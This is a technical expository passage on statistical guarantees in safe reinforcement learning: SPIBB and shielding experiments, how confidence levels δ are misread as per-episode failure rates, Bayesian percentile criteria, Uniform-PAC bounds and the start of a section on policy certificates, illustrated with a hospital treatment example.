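The main test uses a grid of 25 cells. An agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction 75 percent of the time, to each side 10 percent of the time, and backwards 5 percent of the time. Later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 is worth about 0.6 if delayed by 10 steps and about 0.4 if delayed by 18. The best policy has a value of 0.6 and the baseline 0.4.

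Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it with each algorithm and computed the policy's expected return. They repeated this 100,000 times for each of several dataset sizes. Besides the mean, they report the *1%-CVaR* (conditional value at risk), which is the average result in the worst 1 percent of runs, or 1,000 runs. Each run's score is an average over episodes, so the scores vary between runs because the datasets differ.

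The algorithms rank differently by mean performance than by performance in their worst 1 percent of runs. A method that penalises rarely recorded actions had one of the best means when carefully tuned, but in its worst 1 percent of runs on small datasets it learned policies well below the baseline. The looser variant of SPIBB had a similarly good mean and stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1 percent. Ordinary planning, which treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities, beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced what Laroche and colleagues call "catastrophic" policies, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two records of them, and a lucky result in those records leads the planner to overestimate the action's value.

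"Catastrophic" here describes a policy with a low expected return. A CVaR over single episodes would instead measure the average return in the worst episodes. In the example with 1,000 logged uses, nearly every dataset leads to the new treatment, so the policies from the worst 1 percent of datasets have an average value of 0.8, while the worst 1 percent of patients all have a return of 0.

The good results in the worst 1 percent of runs do not follow from the theory. SPIBB builds on an earlier result that requires a minimum number of records for every state-action pair. For this grid, with a permitted loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that minimum is about 8 million. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 5, 20 and 100, and they have no safety theorem for the variant that did best. A competing method, which tests candidate policies on held-out records, worked best with δ = 0.9, a nominal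 confidence of only 10 percent. It was still close to safe in the worst 1 percent of runs. δ is an upper limit on the share of bad datasets, and the true share can be far smaller.

Their other experiments mix several sources of variation. In one, each run also has a new environment and a new baseline, so a bad run may reflect a difficult environment as well as an unlucky dataset. In another, a simulated helicopter learns to land near a target. They drew 20 datasets of each size and trained 15 neural networks per setting on each dataset. The results vary partly because training is random and partly because they estimated each policy's performance from a limited number of simulated steps. Evaluation error alone puts the unchanged baseline's worst-10-percent figure below its mean. The choice of dataset also mattered a great deal. On one preliminary dataset of 10,000 steps, a standard deep-learning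 method averaged 1.7, compared with −0.5 in the main experiment.

Other studies count how often the learned policy misses its target. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) runs 500 independent replications per setting and reports a "rate of mistake", the fraction of datasets for which the chosen policy's true value is below the baseline's. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) counts a failure when the learned policy violates the performance constraints, not when an episode ends badly. It compares this "failure rate" with δ and finds that its two main methods stay below δ at every dataset size.

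Benchmark experiments often keep the dataset fixed. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) trains policies on four standard datasets, scores each final policy over 56 episodes, and gives a 95 percent interval for the mean over 20 runs in most settings. The interval reflects variation between runs on the same data. It does not measure how much the policy would change with another dataset, or how much returns vary between episodes.

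### A threshold for actions and a confidence level for data

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) extends SPIBB with a separate limit on dangerous actions. The method requires knowing which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. It uses the records to build a *shield*, a rule that blocks actions whose risk of reaching an unsafe state before a target is too high.

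The method first puts an interval around each estimated transition probability, so that with probability at least 1−δ, all the intervals contain the true probabilities. Here δ is 0.1, divided equally among the transitions. A problem with 50 states, four actions in each and four possible next states has 800 transitions, so each gets 0.000125. An action with 100 records then has intervals of about ±0.22 around its estimates, and narrowing them to ±0.05 would take about 1,900 records. The method then calculates the highest risk of each action that is consistent with the intervals, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if that risk is below a threshold θ, which is 0.2 in three of the test problems and 0.01 in the fourth.

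δ therefore refers to the dataset and θ to what may happen after an action. But θ is not a failure ceiling for a whole episode, because the shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. Suppose that at each of ten steps an agent can take an action with a 10 percent chance of immediate disaster, and that it could proceed safely afterwards. With θ = 0.2 and accurate estimates, the shield allows the action every time. A policy that takes it at all ten steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Putting θ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 into the formula for both draws would give a bound of 0.28, which would be wrong for this policy.

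Galesloot and colleagues drew 1,000 datasets for each experiment and calculated the expected return of each learned policy. Their 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst ten runs. The runs again differ in their datasets, and in one test problem each run also has a newly generated environment. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In a simplified Pacman with 117,649 states, the average return of the worst ten runs with a shield was higher than the average of all runs without one, at every dataset size.

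In some problems, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew. More data narrows the intervals and usually lowers the estimated worst-case risks, so a fixed θ allows more actions, including some that lower the return.

They also judge safety by expected return rather than by counting failed episodes. Unsafe states carry negative rewards and all other states carry zero or more, so a policy with a negative expected return must sometimes reach an unsafe state, but one with a positive expected return may reach them too. If reaching the goal were worth 1 and falling into a hole −1, a policy that reached the goal in 80 percent of episodes and fell in the other 20 percent would have an expected return of 0.6 before discounting.

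## How the confidence level comes to be read as a chance of failure

In a theorem about offline reinforcement learning, δ limits the share of datasets on which the stated bound is false, but a reader can easily think it limits the share of episodes that go wrong. The theorems are usually correct. The misreading comes from the names, explanations and examples around them, and from a difficulty interpreting confidence levels, which researchers in other fields also have.

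### What the word "failure" refers to

Theorists often call δ the failure probability. By "failure" they mean that the good event does not hold, that is, the estimates fall outside their error bars and the proof no longer applies.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) lists δ as the "failure tolerance" in the pseudocode of the UBEV algorithm and describes controlling "the probability of failure events in which the algorithm behaves poorly". UBEV learns from data it collects by acting, so a failure event here covers an entire learning run, with all its episodes. But a hospital manager who saw "failure tolerance: 0.05" among the settings of a treatment program would probably think the program may fail one patient in twenty.

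Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, ask for algorithms that satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here a(D) is the policy that algorithm a learns from dataset D, and g is a measure that is positive when the policy is unacceptable. They state that D is the random variable, but they also explain that δ "limits the admissible probability of undesirable behavior", which sounds like a limit on how often the policy misbehaves. Suppose the hospital counts a policy as acceptable if it harms at most 10 percent of patients, and sets δ to 0.05. Under the formula, an acceptable policy can still harm 10 percent of patients, though someone who read only the explanation might expect harm to at most 5 percent.

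Later in the paper, Thomas and colleagues distinguish the probability that a given policy causes harm from the probability that an algorithm returns a policy likely to cause harm. They write that the first is "inherent to a solution" and does not depend on the available data. Their method limits the second. This passage agrees with the formula, so the earlier explanation is loosely worded rather than a mistake in the theory.

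### "With probability at least 1−δ"

Many theorems open with the words "with probability at least 1−δ" and leave out what the probability is over. Dann and colleagues begin their main theorem this way. Steier summarises the PAC promise as "with probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy is ε-close to optimal". This summary leaves out the other datasets the hospital could have collected, so it can sound as if the hospital already has a policy that works well 95 percent of the time.

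Papers can leave this out without error because the definitions imply it. "ε-close" compares two values, which are already averages over episodes, so δ can only refer to the data and any random choices the algorithm makes while learning. But Steier's abstract states the guarantee without mentioning values, and Dann and colleagues, like some others, use "return" for the average, defining it as a policy's "total expected reward".

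Other papers add a little notation that makes it hard to mistake δ for a probability over patients. Jin and colleagues attach the subscript D to the probability in their definition of an uncertainty quantifier, and Thomas and colleagues write the dataset inside the formula.

### High stakes and average outcomes

Papers often introduce their guarantees with examples where a single bad outcome matters a great deal. Steier writes that the controller of a self-driving vehicle "must perform reliably from the outset, not merely on average over its lifetime", and then presents the PAC guarantee as what such settings require.

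That guarantee removes one kind of average. *Regret*, the measure Steier argues against, adds up the suboptimality gaps of all the policies a learner uses along the way, so good later policies can make up for bad early ones. The kind of PAC guarantee he describes applies to the one policy the learner finally returns. But that policy's value is still an average over journeys. If even the best possible controller crashes once in 100,000 journeys, a controller with a gap of zero can crash just as often.

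Dann and colleagues take a similar step in arguing for Uniform-PAC bounds, which limit the number of episodes k in which a learner uses a policy with a large gap Δₖ. They point out that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, because ten episodes with a gap of 1 and a thousand episodes with a gap of 0.01 both add up to 10. Counting the large gaps corrects this weakness. They then use drug treatment as an illustration, equating "infrequent severe complications" with "few large Δₖ" and frequent minor side effects with many small ones.

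A gap describes the choice of treatment, not whether a patient has a complication. The treatment that failed one patient in five had a gap of zero because it was the best available. Conversely, a learner that withholds an effective drug and leaves everyone in moderate pain may have a large gap in every episode without a single severe complication.

The medical comparison would be accurate if each treatment always had the same result, as in the maze where every episode is identical. Otherwise, it claims more than the mathematics supports. The paper's other remarks do not have this problem. It warns that even with an optimal regret bound, a learner could go on giving "the worst possible treatment" to infinitely many patients. That is a statement about treatments, and it follows from the theorems. The main theorem also refers explicitly to the "expected return from the start state".

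### Reading the confidence level after the data are in

Even readers who know that δ refers to datasets may misapply it once they have a particular dataset. Statisticians have studied this mistake with *confidence intervals*, which are ranges calculated from data to estimate an unknown quantity such as a mean. A procedure for 95 percent intervals produces a range that contains the true value for 95 percent of the samples it could receive. The 95 percent describes the procedure, just as 1−δ describes an offline algorithm before it has its data.

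Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested how well psychologists understand this. They gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students and 120 researchers. It described a professor who reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, followed by six statements to mark as true or false. All six were false, in the sense that they did not follow from the professor's result, and the instructions explained that this was possible. The percentages who marked each one as true were:

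| Statement, in brief | First-years | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with probability at least 95% | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| The mean is 0 with probability below 5% | 55 | 44 | 47 |
| The hypothesis of a zero mean is probably wrong | 73 | 68 | 86 |
| The mean is in this range with probability 95% | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| One can be 95% confident that the mean is in this range | 49 | 50 | 55 |
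| In 95% of repeated experiments, the mean would be in this range | 66 | 79 | 58 |

On average, the first-years accepted 3.51 of the six statements, the master's students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. Only three researchers rejected all six. People who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, replied that some of these answers could be right if the respondents had another common meaning of "probability" in mind. On their account, when people have nothing else to judge a statement by, being 95 percent confident in it means treating it as "a random selection from a population of statements" that are 95 percent accurate overall. The hospital would then treat its bound as a random selection from those the algorithm could have produced, at least 95 percent of which are true, as long as it had no reason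 to think its own was unusual.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) argue in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a reply to an advance version of that comment, that there is often other information by which to judge the interval. Suppose the professor's interval came from ten people whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.21, and someone reliable then reports that the true standard deviation is 0.15. Among samples whose standard deviation is too high by this much, 99.8 percent give intervals that contain the true mean. The same interval therefore belongs to one group with a success rate of 95 percent and another with a success rate of 99.8 percent, and the definition of a confidence interval doesn't determine which rate to use.

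They also reexamined the answers. Respondents who shared Miller and Ulrich's reading should have accepted the first five statements and rejected the last, but only seven of 151 non-students did so. Of the non-students who agreed that the mean had a 95 percent probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4, only about half agreed that it had at least a 95 percent probability of being above 0, although the second statement follows from the first under any meaning of "probability".

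García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the questionnaire may have produced the result because every statement in it was a misinterpretation. They repeated the study with two more statements that they consider correct. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, report that roughly 50 to 80 percent of the first-year students in that replication still accepted each of the original statements. They add that one of the two new statements is disputed because it gives the fixed mean a probability of 0.95.

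The same difficulty arises with an offline bound. In the example with 50 logged uses of a treatment that really succeeds 80 percent of the time, the penalty at δ = 0.05 is 0.173, so the lower bound on the success rate is false only if 49 or 50 of the recorded uses succeeded. This happens for about one file in 5,000. A hospital with one of those files has a false bound, not one that is 95 percent likely to be true, though it usually can't tell. If it knew from other sources that no treatment for this condition succeeds more than 80 percent of the time, it could see that 50 successes out of 50 had produced an impossible bound of 0.827, even though the procedure's confidence level would still be 95 percent.

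Miller and Ulrich and their critics disagree about whether the 95 percent can apply to one particular interval. Neither interpretation makes it a percentage of future cases, but people do understand it that way. Lytsy and colleagues describe two studies of about 740 researchers in total, many of whom believed that a 95 percent interval would contain 95 percent of the means from future repetitions. The correct figure is about 83 percent, because both the original mean and the new one vary by chance.

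If patients' outcomes follow a bell curve, a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean outcome, computed from 100 patients, contains the outcomes of only about 15 percent of new patients. Reading δ as a policy's failure rate is the same error, because it treats confidence about an average as the frequency of individual outcomes.

Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results, about twelve of them on confidence intervals, and found that misunderstandings were common in every group studied. Most participants were students, psychologists or medical staff, so the review is only indirect evidence about readers of reinforcement learning theorems.

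### Probability as a belief about the environment

Bayesian methods give a probability that applies to the dataset in hand. They start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible environment before the data arrive, and use the data to update it to a *posterior*. The posterior can be used to calculate, for example, the probability that a policy has a value of at least 7, given these records. Morey and colleagues note that the result is unique and meaningful, provided that the prior is also unique and meaningful.

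Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, applied this idea to decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities. Their *percentile criterion* chooses the policy π with the highest possible guaranteed value y, subject to

Pr( V(π, M) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ.

M is an environment drawn from the posterior, and V(π, M) is the policy's expected return in that environment. The posterior probability that the policy's expected return in the real environment is below y is therefore at most δ. The dataset is fixed, and the expected return already averages over the outcomes of new episodes.

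*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one action and three possible results, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Its posterior is the one a uniform prior would produce after 18 records, nine of each good result and none of the bad one. The posterior probability that the next episode ends badly is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. With δ = 0.2, the criterion guarantees an average return of about 0.15, because the bad result's frequency is at most 7.7 percent with 80 percent probability.

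Behzadian and colleagues write the criterion correctly and mark the probability as taken over the posterior. But they explain δ as a bound on the probability that the policy "fails to achieve a return of at least y when deployed". In the example, an episode returns either 0.25 or −1, so it falls short of 0.15 only when it returns −1. That happens with probability 4.8 percent, while δ is 20 percent.

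The chance of failure can also be much higher than δ. Suppose a very large file shows the bad result in 30 percent of cases. The average return is then almost certainly close to −0.125, so even with δ = 0.001 the criterion can guarantee a figure just below that. Yet 30 percent of episodes return −1. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general reason: under mild conditions, the variance of the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of records N grows. More records therefore reduce uncertainty about the environment without making the episodes any less variable.

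The literature also describes the criterion as optimising the *value at risk* of the expected return. In finance, value at risk is usually a loss that the investor will exceed on, say, 5 percent of days. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the term typically applies to "internal" uncertainty, the chance variation of outcomes when the model is known. The percentile criterion applies it to uncertainty about the model instead. Someone who knows the financial meaning could easily mistake the 5 percent for a share of bad episodes.

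Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so Behzadian and colleagues approximate it. They construct a set of environments with posterior probability of at least 1−δ and plan for the worst one in the set. In their example, with δ at 0.2, a set of the usual shape guarantees an average return of only −0.06. A set of about the same volume, but narrower in the direction that affects the return, gives a figure close to the exact one at the same δ. They write that the resulting policy is "less likely to fail catastrophically due to model errors". This claim does not cover catastrophes that an accurate model would predict.

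### Acting on beliefs about safety

Thomas and colleagues object to rules that let an algorithm choose any policy to which it assigns a high enough probability of being safe. In their example, a safe policy for a robot is one whose probability of harming a person is below a threshold set by the user, which is separate from δ. The rule would pick the best-performing policy among those to which the algorithm, given the data, assigns a probability of at least 1−δ of being safe.

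Their main complaint is that such a rule can return unsafe policies with high probability. If there are |Θ| candidate policies, the probability can be as large as

min{ 1, δ|Θ| }.

The reason is that the algorithm selects the policy with the best expected performance among those that pass the check, which can favor unsafe policies that passed by mistake. Suppose 100 unsafe policies would all perform better than the safe ones, and each has an independent 5 percent chance that misleading data make it look safe. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent, and the algorithm will then choose an unsafe policy. With ten such policies, the chance is still 40 percent, even though each individual check has an error rate of only 5 percent.

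This argument applies to the measures of belief that Thomas and colleagues name, which are based on likelihoods or on inequalities like Hoeffding's. A Bayesian can reply that a true posterior behaves differently. Once the dataset is fixed, so is the chosen policy, and if the rule accepts only policies with a posterior probability of at least 1−δ of being safe, then

Pr( a(D) is unsafe | D ) ≤ δ

for every dataset. Averaging over datasets leaves the bound at δ, however many candidates there were. The prior already allows for the possibility that most candidates are unsafe, so one lucky record does less to change the belief.

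But that average is taken over environments drawn from the prior as well as over datasets, so the error rate in one particular environment can be far higher than δ. Dann and colleagues make the same point when they set aside Bayesian guarantees that "only hold in expectation with respect to a distribution over problem instances". Suppose the hospital's prior gives a new treatment a 99 percent probability of being safe, and the file is too small to change that probability much. With δ = 0.05, the rule accepts the treatment. If the treatment is unsafe, the rule will accept it for nearly every file of that size the hospital could have collected, so the probability of an unsafe choice over repeated datasets is close to 1.

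Thomas and colleagues want protection in whatever environment the hospital actually faces, and by that standard the rule has failed badly. A Bayesian would answer that such environments make up only 1 percent of those the prior allows. How reassuring this is depends on where the prior came from. The 1 percent is based on evidence if 990 of 1,000 comparable treatments turned out to be safe, but not if someone chose the prior because it made the calculation convenient.

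## Uniform-PAC bounds: counting the episodes in which a poor policy is played

Uniform-PAC bounds apply to online learners, which act and learn at the same time. They limit the number of episodes in which the learner follows a poor policy, so they seem closer to a failure rate than a bound on one learned policy does. An episode is counted if its policy was poor, whatever happened to the patient.

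Suppose the hospital's algorithm treats patients one after another and revises its policy after each. If π_k is the policy for patient k, the gap in that episode is

Δ_k = V(π*) − V(π_k).

A *learning run* is the whole infinite sequence of episodes. N_ε is the number of episodes in the run with a gap above ε, and the regret R(K) is the sum of the gaps in the first K episodes.

### Three guarantees for a learning run

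Dann and colleagues compare guarantees of the following kinds, where F stands for some polynomial in the quantities shown and the size of the problem:

| Guarantee | What holds with probability at least 1−δ |
|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-PAC | N_ε ≤ F(1/ε, log 1/δ) for one ε chosen in advance |
| High-probability regret | R(K) ≤ F(K, log 1/δ) for a given K or, in a stronger version, for every K |
| Uniform-PAC | N_ε ≤ F(1/ε, log 1/δ) for every ε above 0 at once |

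The PAC guarantee here is the counting kind that Strehl and colleagues used, not a guarantee about one final policy. In all three guarantees, δ is a probability over learning runs. A run includes every patient who arrives, how each one responds and any random choices the algorithm makes. If the hospital could start again many times, at most a share δ of its runs would break the bound. Within a single run, δ does not limit the share of patients who receive a poor policy.

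A plain PAC guarantee for ε = 0.1 does not limit the number of episodes with a gap of 0.05, so the learner may keep a policy with that gap forever. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms do this because they stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best.

A good regret bound has a different weakness, because it can hold even if the learner plays a bad policy infinitely often. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives the example of a learner with a gap of 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no gap in the others. After a million episodes its regret is only 1,000, an average of 0.001 per episode, and the average keeps falling.

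Uniform-PAC rules out both a permanent gap of 0.05 and a gap of 1 that keeps coming back, because either would make N_ε infinite at ε = 0.04. On every run where the bound holds, only finitely many episodes have a gap larger than any given ε, so the gaps converge to zero.

### Optimism with error bars that never expire

To show that an algorithm can meet this standard, Dann and colleagues designed UBEV, short for "upper bounding the expected next state value". Before each episode it plans backwards from the last step, as pessimistic value iteration does, but it adds an allowance for uncertainty instead of subtracting one. For a state, action and step that it has recorded n times, the error bar is

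φ = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. (For n below 3, the first term is zero.) At step t, UBEV adds φ to the average recorded reward and (H−t)·φ to the average estimated value of the next state. It caps both sums at the highest values they could have, picks the action with the largest total, follows the resulting policy for one episode and plans again with the new records.

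Optimism suits an online learner, which can correct an overestimate by trying the treatment again.

The error bars have to hold after every one of an unlimited number of episodes. Bars that shrink like 1/√n will eventually fail because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n independent results with standard deviation σ keeps straying from its expectation by about σ·√(2 ln ln n / n), however large n gets. A simple remedy is to allow the bar at sample size n a failure probability proportional to δ/n². Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, the total failure probability can stay within δ, and the bars shrink like √(ln n / n). UBEV's bars shrink faster, like √(ln ln n / n), which is the best possible rate for bars that hold at all sample sizes.

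With 50 states, four actions, twelve steps and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.41 after 100 records, 0.043 after 10,000 and 0.0043 after a million. Without the double logarithm, φ would be 0.0037 after a million records, so keeping the bound valid indefinitely increases φ by about 18 percent there.

Under UBEV, a neglected treatment's bar stays the same, because n counts only the records of that treatment. Several earlier algorithms use bars proportional to √(log k / n), where k is the number of episodes so far. When such an algorithm neglects a treatment, the treatment's bar slowly widens until the algorithm tries it again, and this happens infinitely often.

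The good event in UBEV's proof, which has probability at least 1−δ, is that all the error bars hold in every episode of the run. On that event, the algorithm's optimistic estimate is at least V(π*), so Δ_k is at most the estimate minus V(π_k). That difference depends on the error bars averaged over episodes of π_k, the policy the learner is about to follow. In the offline proof, the bars that mattered were those along the best policy's episodes, where the dataset might have few records. Here, a poor policy can stay in use only while it leads to states and actions with wide bars, and each use adds records that narrow them.

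Dann and colleagues conclude that with probability at least 1−δ, for every ε at once, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min{1 + εS²A, S},

multiplied by logarithmic factors, one of which contains δ. No algorithm can guarantee a count of a smaller order than SAH³/ε². When ε is below 1/(S²A), UBEV's bound is therefore within a factor of H of the best possible, apart from logarithms.

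With the same 50 states, four actions and twelve steps, the formula still gives about 830 million episodes for ε = 0.5, before constants and logarithms. No hospital will treat that many sepsis patients, so the theorem's contribution is the rate at which the count grows.

In simulations on randomly generated problems with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than an algorithm that differed from it mainly in having √(log k / n) bars. Dann and colleagues also tested three older PAC algorithms, after shortening their waiting periods by a factor of 1,000 or, in one case, a million. Otherwise, these algorithms would not have changed their policy once in 10 million episodes, even with five states.

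### From the count to the regret

A bound on N_ε for every ε also limits the regret. An episode with a gap of 0.3 counts towards N_ε for every ε from 0 up to 0.3, so the size of its gap equals the length of the range over which it counts. Adding up the first K episodes gives

R(K) = ∫₀ᴴ N_ε(K) dε,

where N_ε(K) is the number of those K episodes with a gap above ε.

Suppose that N_ε is at most C/ε² for every ε, leaving out logarithms. N_ε(K) also cannot exceed K. The two limits are equal at ε₀ = √(C/K). Below ε₀ the limit of K is the smaller one, and this part of the integral is at most Kε₀ = √(CK). Above ε₀, the integral of C/ε² is less than C/ε₀, which is again √(CK). Therefore

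R(K) ≤ 2√(CK).

For C = 100, at most 100 episodes have a gap above 1, at most 10,000 have a gap above 0.1, and at most a million have a gap above 0.01. The regret after a million episodes is at most 20,000, or an average of 0.02 per episode.

A PAC bound at ε = 0.1 alone would give a much weaker regret bound. With H = 12, it would allow 10,000 episodes with a gap of 12 and 990,000 with a gap of 0.1, for a total regret of 219,000. Converting a regret bound into a PAC bound also loses information. A regret of 20,000 is compatible with nearly 200,000 episodes with gaps just above 0.1, and that number grows as the run continues, while the Uniform-PAC limit stays at 10,000.

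### Late mistakes and unavoidable failures

The bound does not determine when the bad episodes occur. In the example with C = 100, the hundred episodes with a gap above 1 could be the first hundred or be scattered over the next billion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object to this because patients in a clinical trial, for example, should get better treatment as evidence accumulates. They propose a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1−δ, the gap in every episode k is below a stated function of k that eventually decreases. If that function is √(C/k), a gap above ε can occur only before episode C/ε². For C = 100, no gap would exceed 0.1 after episode 10,000.

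Liu and colleagues prove that some algorithms achieve this rate, up to logarithms, in *bandit* problems, where each episode is a single choice among fixed options. These algorithms permanently discard options that the data show to be inferior. An optimistic algorithm called lil'UCB has a nearly optimal Uniform-PAC bound but falls short of the stronger standard. In a problem with two options, it can have a gap of order t^(−1/4) in some late round t, whereas the discarding algorithms guarantee a gap of at most about t^(−1/2). At a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.03 against 0.001. For problems with several steps, Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm with the faster rate, but it must consider every deterministic policy. With 50 states, four actions and twelve steps, there are 4⁶⁰⁰ such policies.

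If the learner uses the earlier treatment that fails one patient in five, and no better one exists, N_ε is zero for every ε, but the treatment still fails about 200,000 of the first million patients. In a one-step problem with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the regret is how many more failures are expected under the policies used than under the best policy. With C = 100, the bound allows at most 20,000 of these extra failures on top of the 200,000. The bound therefore limits the failures that a better choice of treatment would have avoided.

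*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) adds safety constraints and counts the episodes in which a policy violates one by more than ε, as well as those with a large gap. The constraints, like the gap, apply to expected totals, so a policy can satisfy them while some patients fall far short of the required level. The bound on both counts grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128.

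### The runs that δ leaves out

With δ = 0.05, up to one run in twenty may violate the Uniform-PAC bound, and nothing limits the number of bad episodes in those runs. Dann and colleagues describe an algorithm that either follows a poor policy forever, with probability δ, or follows the best policy forever. They use this example to show that a high-probability regret bound does not control the average regret over all runs. The algorithm also satisfies Uniform-PAC because 95 percent of its runs have no bad episodes, even though every patient in the other 5 percent receives the poor policy.

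Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that the last-iterate guarantee has the same weakness. They propose bounding the expected value of N_ε over all runs, including the exceptional ones. If this expectation is finite for every ε, the gap converges to zero with probability 1. If it is at most C/ε², the same calculation as before shows that the expected regret is at most 2√(CK). Markov's inequality then gives a loose PAC bound. For example, if the expected count is 10,000, the count is at most 200,000 with probability at least 95 percent.

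Earlier theory seemed to rule this out, because Dann and colleagues had argued that no algorithm could have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than K. Suppose two treatments succeed 60 and 50 percent of the time. For the count to be finite, the learner must, on at least some runs, give up the second treatment after a limited number of tries. If that treatment really succeeded 70 percent of the time, the same records could arise by bad luck. The learner would then permanently abandon the better treatment, and its expected regret would grow in proportion to K.

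Sukenik and Merlis observe that this argument assumes deterministic policies. A randomised policy can keep using the second treatment with a small probability, which keeps its gap below ε while the evidence accumulates. They prove that no deterministic algorithm has a finite expected count at every ε in all bandit problems with rewards of 0 or 1, but that *Thompson sampling* does. This algorithm draws a random value for each option from a bell curve around the option's average recorded reward, then picks the option with the highest value. The curve gets narrower the more often the option has been tried. With m options, the algorithm's expected count is at most of order m³/ε².

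The count can also leave out episodes in which a randomised policy gives a patient a much worse treatment. If a policy randomly gives one patient in a hundred a treatment whose success rate is 50 percentage points lower than the best treatment's, its gap is 0.005. At ε = 0.01 none of its episodes count, even though some patients continue to get the worse treatment.

### Larger problems

UBEV keeps separate records for every state, which is impossible when states vary as much as real patients do. Jiafan He and colleagues obtained the first Uniform-PAC bound for linear problems, where rewards and transition probabilities depend on d known features. The usual linear methods fit one model to all past data, and their error bars grow with log k. He and colleagues' method instead sorts the records into levels according to how uncertain each was when it arrived. Each level holds a limited number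 of records, so its error bars don't grow with k.

*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extends the idea to nonlinear models. Its bound uses two measures of complexity: d_K, which reflects how many distinct functions the model can represent, and d_E, the *eluder dimension*, which reflects how long new inputs can remain unpredictable from earlier ones. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes only that each policy's values are approximately linear in the features, but it requires deterministic transitions, though starting states and rewards may be random. Its algorithm stops changing the policy in states it has explored well, so that old records still describe the policy in use.

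| Source | Setting | Episodes with a gap above ε, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Dann and colleagues | Finitely many states, small ε | SAH⁴/ε² |
| He and colleagues | Linear rewards and transitions | d³H⁵/ε² |
| Wu and colleagues | Nonlinear models | H³·d_K·d_E/ε² |
| Ke and colleagues | Approximately linear values, deterministic transitions | d²H⁶/ε², for ε above a floor set by the model's error |

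These assumptions are hard to check in practice. One open problem Steier lists is proving Uniform-PAC guarantees for kernel methods and very large models under conditions that researchers can verify from data.

### One policy from a fixed dataset

An offline learner produces one policy with one gap, so if the hospital uses it for K patients, the number of episodes with a gap above ε is either 0 or K. An offline guarantee of a gap of at most ε means that this number is 0 for at least a share 1−δ of datasets and may be K for the rest. The regret grows at a constant rate. A gap of 0.02 gives a regret of 20,000 over a million episodes, the same as the limit in the online example. Over 100 million episodes, the regret reaches 2 million, while the online limit rises only to 200,000.

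UBEV's error bars could still be useful offline. If the hospital added new records every month and reran its pessimistic algorithm, error bars that hold at all sample sizes would cover every rerun with a single δ.

The bound on the count would not carry over, because it relies on the learner trying uncertain actions. In the two-dose example, the pessimistic learner chose the low dose because the file held only four records of the high one. Suppose the true success rates are 70 percent for the low dose and 90 percent for the high. The hospital follows the policy, so all its new records concern the low dose, whose score rises towards 0.70. The high dose still has four records and the same low score, so every later patient gets the low dose, with a gap of 0.2. The number of episodes with a gap above 0.1 therefore grows without limit.

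## Policy certificates: a bound announced before each episode

A Uniform-PAC bound limits how many episodes use a poor policy, but it doesn't identify those episodes. When the next patient arrives, the hospital can't tell whether the learner will use its best-tested treatment or try one it has little data on. The hospital can't judge the policy from that patient's outcome either, because good policies sometimes have bad results.

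*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the learner announce a bound before each episode, so that people can step in when the bound isn't good enough. Before episode k, the learner sees any background information about the patient, such as age and medical history, called the *context*. It then outputs a policy π_k and two certificates. The *return certificate* is an interval meant to contain V(π_k), the policy's value for patients with that context. The *optimality certificate*, ε_k, is an upper limit on the gap Δ_k.

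### The IPOC definition

An algorithm satisfies an *individual policy certificate* (IPOC) bound F if ε_k is never smaller than the width of the interval and, with probability at least 1−δ, two conditions both hold:

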